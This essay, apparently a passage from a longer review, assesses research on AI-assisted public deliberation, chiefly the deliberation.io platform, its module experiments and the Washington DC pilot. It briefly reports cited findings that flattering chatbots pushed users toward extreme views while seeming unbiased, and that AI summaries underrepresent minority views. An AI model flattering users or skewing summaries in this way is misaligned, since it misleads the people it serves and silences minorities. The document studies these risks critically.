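Tsai does want some of these discussions to produce decisions. In *Rediscovering the Pleasures of Pluralism*, Tsai and Pentland (2024) propose digital infrastructure for collective decision-making and direct democracy, both local and national. Their chapter is part of *The Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford collection of essays on the futures AI might bring about.

The chapter starts with a problem that predates social media. Americans have turned from local affairs to national politics, and party allegiance now overlaps with religion, race, neighborhood and even taste in groceries. The churches, unions and fraternal organizations that once brought different people together have declined. Many people now send money to an organization and leave the work to its staff, so they get little practice making decisions with others. Tsai's first book had shown how much a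 temple or lineage could matter to a Chinese village, and here she and Pentland ask whether an online space could do some of what those American groups once did.

Tsai and Pentland think reviving local politics would help but would not be enough. Many American towns are effectively dominated by one party, and a purely local revival could harden the divisions between them. Tsai and Pentland therefore want infrastructure that also connects people across towns. It has to make people want to talk to each other, and then to understand each other's needs.

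Their answer to the first problem is to let people keep their distance. In a physical square, someone could watch an argument from the edge, chat with a neighbor and come back later. Online, people can either put up with the shouting or leave. In her April talk, Tsai called the missing option "reserved sociability" and compared it to watching the street from a balcony. She drew on the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who observed that people forced too close together withdraw into their private spaces. A platform could offer summaries and visualizations to people who only want to watch, and let them join in when they become interested. It would check that participants are real people entitled to take part, but could let them remain anonymous. Besides Polis, Tsai cited the School of Possibilities, an AI-enabled platform piloted in Romania for public discussion of school reform.

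Reserved sociability might well bring in people who dislike political arguments, but it might also fill a platform with spectators. Somebody still has to write the comments and weigh the options, and if most people only watch, the most committed will decide for them. Tsai expects observers to start participating gradually, which an experiment could test by tracking how many of them later contribute.

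Tsai and Pentland have some evidence that very large groups can decide things well. They cite experiments on digital networks, some with tens of millions of people, in which nonexperts made practical and productive decisions. But they say this happens only under certain conditions, including shared knowledge among communities with similar concerns and information about those communities' recent actions and the outcomes. A national argument about abortion or immigration does not obviously meet those conditions. They also say such digital platforms need rigorous testing and public bodies should regulate or run them.

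The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, another contributor to the collection, took a more defensive approach. In *Protected Democracy* (2025), he wants to safeguard democracy from AI through "protected democratic deliberation," which resembles a citizens' assembly. Such an assembly would be easier to shield from manipulation than a national platform, but far fewer people could take part.

### Why would officials listen?

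The political scientist Daniel Berliner raised the objection closest to Tsai's own field. His *Boston Review* essay, *What AI Can't Do for Democracy*, lists her team among the optimists and quotes its claim that online platforms and generative AI offer "extraordinary new opportunities" to deliberate at scale. He agrees that politicians often misjudge what the public needs, but argues that the deeper problem is power. Where officials have no incentive to do what citizens want, hearing more from citizens will change little, and a consultation may even make an unresponsive government look legitimate.

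Tsai sees some uses for AI. City governments can learn from complaints and agencies from public comments, and AI can sometimes help process them. In other cases, officials can understand what people say only by paying attention themselves and knowing the local context.

Tsai should find this objection hard to dismiss. Her first book started from the same question about officials' incentives, and her Kenyan education study found no evidence that informing people changed what they did. She also acknowledged in the April talk that representatives' interests can diverge from those of their constituents, which makes corruption possible. Direct democracy partly answers the objection, because citizens who make a decision themselves do not have to persuade a representative. But officials would still have to agree to be bound by the platform and then carry out the decisions made on it, and Tsai does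 not explain in the talk or the October article why they would. Where the government is the problem, having public bodies run the platforms could make matters worse, because the government would choose the questions.

### Do people want to talk to a machine?

Tsai returned to the subject at MIT's 2026 AI and Society Forum, on a panel with the election scholar Charles Stewart III and Bailey Flanigan, another MIT professor. In *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, published that June, Daniel (2026) reported her saying that AI in many ways runs against the norms and commitments a healthy democracy needs. She argued that designers should therefore know the principles on which democracy rests. She named five: agency, political equality, mutual respect, inclusion and autonomy. These are largely the values of the 2024 framework.

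She was still hopeful that AI could have positive effects on democracy if people designed it with the right principles and evaluated it rigorously. According to Daniel, she said her research had shown that some people are more comfortable interacting with machines. She also mentioned her team's Socratic chatbot, which asks people to explain their views and seems to moderate their positions.

A German experiment suggests that the average person is less comfortable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 adults in February 2025. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarizing contributions, checking facts and spotting disruption. The researchers described three of the six, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done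 by humans. After each task, they asked how interested the respondent would be in joining such a session, and whether the process seemed fair, trustworthy and open to different views.

People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and they expected worse deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty." The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI benefited society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw it as a risk.

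This does not contradict Tsai's remark, which was only about some people, because average interest can fall even if a minority prefers AI. The experiment measured interest in an imagined session, and someone who dislikes the idea of an AI moderator might not mind a real one, so it cannot show how many people would stay away from an actual session. It also compared AI with human facilitators, but a national discussion might never have enough human facilitators.

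The penalty is still a problem for a platform that claims to include everyone. If people who distrust AI stay away, the participants will be unrepresentative, and recruiting by age, region or education won't necessarily correct that. Tsai did not address this in her reported forum remarks, but her lab has acknowledged the distrust. In the reading list *Generative AI & Democracy, SERC Reading Group*, Chen (2025) warns that using generative AI in deliberation platforms and government services could reduce trust in government and public debate.

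## What has deliberation.io been shown to do?

Deliberation.io is software that implements several ideas Tsai and Pentland published in 2024, and their team has tested parts of it in randomized experiments. People with extreme views became more moderate after an AI questioned them about their reasons, although the change only partly lasted. Other features made people more willing to act on a shared opinion, or more likely to see the process as legitimate. Washington, DC, began using the platform in 2025, but there is no public evidence that it changed a policy there.

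### A deliberation from start to finish

Suppose an organizer wants to know whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns, the question in the team's first large experiment. The organizer builds the deliberation from ready-made modules (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025, *DELIBERATION.IO*) and sends out a public link. After opening the link, a participant rates the policy on a slider. Face of the Crowd then charts everyone's ratings, so she can see whether her view is common or rare.

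Next, in the AI Socratic dialogue, she answers open questions from a language model about her reasons. The model offers no opinion. She then writes a comment explaining her position and votes on other people's comments, but she cannot reply to them. The software links her answers through an anonymous code. At the end, she may see a summary of what the group thought.

The experiments varied one feature at a time, so they cannot show the effect of the whole sequence of modules, which organizers can shorten or reorder. For example, seeing other participants' views first might make people more or less open to the AI's questions.

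Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Berkeley built the platform. Work began in August 2024, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Pentland is the faculty lead, and José Ramón Enríquez, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, runs the project day to day. Jiaxin Pei works on the AI, and Lula Chen of MIT GOV/LAB coordinates the partnership with Washington. Tsai wrote the paper describing the system with six co-authors. *Reimagining Democratic Engagement*, a copy of the platform's home page on another website, lists her and Pentland as the team's leaders. These sources don't show who designed which module, so the credit belongs to the team as a whole.

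### Does the Socratic AI moderate people's views?

The largest study, *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025), reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. Enríquez is the only author. He lists it as his job market paper, which a young academic presents when applying for posts and which usually has a single author. The home page lists an earlier paper on the Socratic module with seven authors, including Tsai.

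The first experiment used the gun question. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, the project's entry in a public registry of trials, planned for 300 people in each of five conditions:

| Condition | What participants did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's questions about their own argument | The module itself |
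| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Whether reflecting alone has the same effect |
| Emotion regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with an AI | Whether calming down has the same effect |
| Grammar correction | Got help with spelling and style from an AI | Whether any contact with an AI has the same effect |
| Waiting | Watched a loading page for two minutes | Whether a pause has the same effect |

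Enríquez found that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the written paragraph, the emotional conversation or the grammar help. People who wrote the paragraph also gave reasons for their own side, so the effect seems to come from answering questions and not just from writing the reasons down.

The second experiment compared the Socratic AI with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. Participants with extreme views again moderated them. They also became less likely to endorse extreme comments and gave more to causes associated with the other party. The donations matter because participants who guess what the researchers want can easily move a slider, but donating costs them money. The tendency of extreme answers to move towards the middle when people answer a second time cannot explain the difference between the groups,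 because it would affect the grammar group too.

The size of the shift is less clear. Enríquez gives no effect sizes in his abstract. Pei and colleagues call the module's effects "substantial and economically meaningful," but they do not state sample sizes or exact estimates in their text. Their chart of changes in position, which has the same conditions as the gun experiment, extends only to 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The average shift was therefore less than half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. That could still matter in a close vote, but it is far from a complete reversal of opinion.

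A month later the results were mixed, and becoming more moderate on one issue had almost no effect on people's views of other issues. The mixed results after a month matter little to a city that wants considered opinions before a decision next week. But Tsai's 2024 framework also aimed for platforms to make people more capable citizens. A habit of reflection should carry over from one issue to another, such as from abortion to guns, and this study gives little sign that it did.

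The effect was concentrated among people who were unsure of their views at the start, followed the lead of political elites or rarely talked to supporters of the other party. Enríquez reports that participants felt as much in control as those in the other conditions. But people do not always notice influence. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues that AI should support deliberation at scale, cites experiments in which chatbots that flattered users' opinions made users more extreme and more certain, yet the users thought these chatbots were unbiased. People swayed by neutral questions might be swayed just as easily by slanted ones, so the wording of the AI's instructions deserves as much scrutiny as its average effect.

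Moderation is also an odd measure of success, because an extreme view may be right and a moderate one may be badly reasoned. The case for the module would be strongest if people understood the issue better after finishing it.

### Better arguments, or just more sides?

The team's papers seem to disagree about the role of better arguments. Pei and colleagues credit the Socratic dialogue with "more thoughtful arguments." Enríquez analyzed the text of the conversations and concluded that moderation came from considering more perspectives, not from better arguments. He presents this as a challenge to standard theories of deliberation, which expect people to change their minds because they hear or produce better reasons.

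The way the team measured thoughtfulness may explain much of the difference. In the registry, Braley defined a score from 0 to 6 based on clarity, coherence and depth, with human coders and a language model as raters. Diversity of perspective was a separate, secondary outcome, but Pei and colleagues include it in the score they report. A participant who mentioned one more point of view could therefore get a higher score without arguing any better.

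The two papers also differ in what they assess. The thoughtfulness score was meant to judge a participant's main comment, while Enríquez examined the conversation with the AI. And a module can improve people's arguments and moderate their views without the better arguments causing the moderation. Separate results for each part of the score would settle whether the arguments got better. Until the team publishes them, it is safer to conclude that the AI makes people consider more sides of a question, which is useful in a public consultation even if their logic stays the same.

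Researchers register a trial to record what they plan to measure before they can see which results look good. Braley's team registered this trial on February 26, 2025, but gave February 6 to 28 as the dates of the intervention. If those dates are right, most of the first experiment was over before the team registered it. Enríquez calls both experiments preregistered. That may be true of the second. The team could also have written its plan for the first before looking at any data, but the registration date does not prove that it did.

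The entry lists two primary outcomes, thoughtfulness first and moderation second. Enríquez focuses on moderation, which is legitimate because it was always a primary outcome, but his abstract does not show that the project started with argument quality. The abstract also omits a part of the plan that is relevant to Pentland and Tsai's idea of rewarding participation with lotteries. Some participants could earn an extra dollar if their argument ranked in the top quarter for thoughtfulness, and others could win a one-in-ten chance at $10. The expected reward was the same, so the comparison could have shown whether a lottery motivates people better than cash.

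### The crowd, the order of comments and the AI's summary

Tsai is an author of all three studies of the platform's other main features. Braley led the one on Face of the Crowd, which concerned whether the military should be used against peaceful protest. According to Pei and colleagues, participants who saw the chart of opinion agreed more across party lines that peaceful protest deserves protection, and became more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives.

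One explanation is that people had underestimated how many others agreed with them, and the chart corrected the mistake. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland prefer this explanation, noting that correcting misperceptions was among the most effective of the 25 interventions in the study that Pentland and Tsai had cited. But conformity could produce the same result. A good test would use an issue that splits the public evenly. If the chart works by correcting mistakes, it should make people more accurate about the split without pushing them to either side. The published test used only one issue, so it gives little idea of what would happen with abortion or immigration.

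Chen led a pilot study of comment ordering. The researchers asked participants for their views, then showed them comments in one of three orders: random, from most similar to their own view to most different, or the reverse. Those who started with similar comments and ended with different ones found the process more legitimate than those who read in random order. They also felt better represented and reported a stronger sense of respect. Reading similar views first may make it easier to listen to opposing ones. Pei and colleagues do not give results for the reverse order or say whether any order made people more willing to support the final decision, which the researchers also asked about.

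This finding should worry Tsai as well as please her. The order of the comments made the process seem fairer without giving participants more power over the outcome. A government that meant to ignore its citizens could order comments the same way, which is close to the danger Berliner warned of. The obvious protection is to tell people how the platform orders the comments and let them change the order.

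Dynamic Deliberation gives AI the largest role. Between rounds of discussion, a language model writes statements that it predicts the group will accept, and participants vote on them. The model then suggests a focus for the next round, so that the group can build on any agreement. Braley, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Moderation* that this led to more nuanced conversations, and that participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views, though the abstract contains no numbers.

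This module is in tension with the team's stated principles. Pentland and Tsai worried in 2024 that showing people an AI's consensus statement might steer them toward it. In the 2026 paper, which Tsai did not co-write, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland go further. They distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have already made from AI that generates the statement, and say the second risks replacing human deliberation. Dynamic Deliberation generates statements. Participants vote on them, which is a real safeguard, but they can only reject what the AI has written and may not notice what it has left out. The 2026 paper cites work by Shenzhe Zhu, Pei, Pentland and others showing that AI summaries consistently underrepresent minority views. Participants' preference for the outcome is therefore a poor test by itself, because a majority may well like a statement that leaves out minority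 views.

Deliberation.io leaves the discussion to people, which most of them seem to prefer. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, a role Tsai's principles rule out. Most of their 746 participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. But they preferred an agent that argued for them to a single AI that interviewed them and then wrote the policy, and the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. The other members of these discussions were also AI agents, so the study does not show how people would compare using an agent with talking to other people.

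MIT GOV/LAB calls the results of the four module studies preliminary and says that each feature "may" have its effect. This summary is fairer than the system paper's, which is more confident. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland also concede that the studies show individual components working under favorable conditions, but not yet that they work reliably wherever a government or group adopts them.

### The Washington pilot

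Washington was the first American city to use deliberation.io. The Stanford Daily reported that the team held deliberations there on AI in education in March 2025, in person and online. On July 1, the city announced a formal pilot in *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program of New Platform* (DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, 2025). The pilot was built around a public listening session on AI planned for two weeks later. Edinger wrote in *Washington DC will pilot AI* that the session would cover language access, accessibility, communication and usability.

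Online, the city asked a broader question: "How much should DC Government be involved in supporting AI innovation?" Participants could answer anonymously, read and vote on comments, and respond to follow-up questions, according to StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, published four months into the pilot. The city could learn something about residents' appetite for AI from answers to such a general question, but little about any particular policy. The mayor had also already set the main direction by adopting AI values and an 18-month plan in February 2024.

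The platform did not check whether participants lived in Washington. Stephen Miller, the city's chief technology officer, told StateScoop that the city chose this because it also wanted to hear from commuters. Chen said most participants were residents and city employees from all eight wards, with some from Maryland and Virginia. It is fair for commuters to have a say about services they use, but including people from every ward does not make a group representative, and city employees have their own interest in how the government uses AI.

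The lack of checks is also hard to reconcile with the team's description of its software. Enríquez and colleagues say deliberation.io requires identity verification while letting people use pseudonyms, but the system paper describes only a public link and an anonymous code for each participant. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, since an identity check might confirm that someone is a real person without establishing where they live. Still, Tsai and Pentland wanted platforms to confirm that participants were entitled to take part. Face of the Crowd depends on this because, if one group shares the link widely, the chart will present that group's opinion to everyone else as the city's.

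Officials have said little about what they learned. The Stanford Daily reported that, according to the city's technology office, the main conclusion of the July session was that people want AI to make it easier to deal with the government. People who choose to attend a session on AI in city services may be unusually interested in it, so this is weak evidence about residents in general. Miller said the platform had improved the process and that the city was considering using it for budgets and economic development. He praised the project's openness, saying the public could scrutinize the data, but also said that only the city's and the universities' teams had access to it. Perhaps he meant that the public would see results while individual answers stayed private.

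The city's announcement said the partners would analyze the data and share a report when the pilot ended. In late 2025 the pilot still had no end date. By December 2026 there was no sign of a public report, a participant count or a policy that the city had changed because of what people wrote. The deliberations may have influenced officials without leaving a public record, but residents who took part have no way to find out.

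Even less is known about Ghana. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the team has worked with partners in the US and Ghana on topics including AI in education, digital services, human rights and governance reforms, but doesn't say which topics each country covered. Enríquez, in *Translational Research and Perspectives*, calls both deployments active. Neither page gives results. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *José Ramón Enríquez*, Enríquez's 2025–26 fellowship was meant to support a series of field experiments, with a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries. Such experiments would be valuable because the published tests relied mainly on American political issues and paid participants who had no decision to make.

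### Can a city govern such a tool?

*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the technology for large-scale deliberation already exists and that governments are the bottleneck because they lack the staff, procurement rules, legal frameworks and auditing skills to use it responsibly. Weinberg describes a familiar pattern in which an agency without technical experts writes a vague specification, a vendor interprets it generously, and nobody exercises the right to inspect the algorithm.

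Weinberg does not discuss deliberation.io, whose design avoids some of these problems. The code is open source, so a city need not depend on one company, and Miller preferred a university partnership to a commercial vendor partly for its transparency. But open code only helps if someone reads it, and Washington relied on the researchers who built the platform to help analyze the results. Those researchers have a professional interest in its success. An independent auditor would be better placed to check, for instance, whether the comments people saw first were representative.

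Weinberg also wants governments to let participants correct AI-written summaries before officials see them, and to show how public input affected later decisions. He reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Washington has not published a comparable number. Weinberg's diagnosis fits this part of the record well, because publishing a participant count and a list of what officials did with the comments requires little money and no advanced AI.

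His claim that the tools are ready is less convincing. The Socratic module's effects faded unevenly within a month, and the public evidence for Face of the Crowd comes from one issue. Even a city with excellent auditors could not tell from these studies whether the platform improves a real decision. To find out, it could invite a random sample of residents, assign some to deliberation.io and others to an ordinary online survey, and commit in advance to responding publicly to both groups' recommendations.
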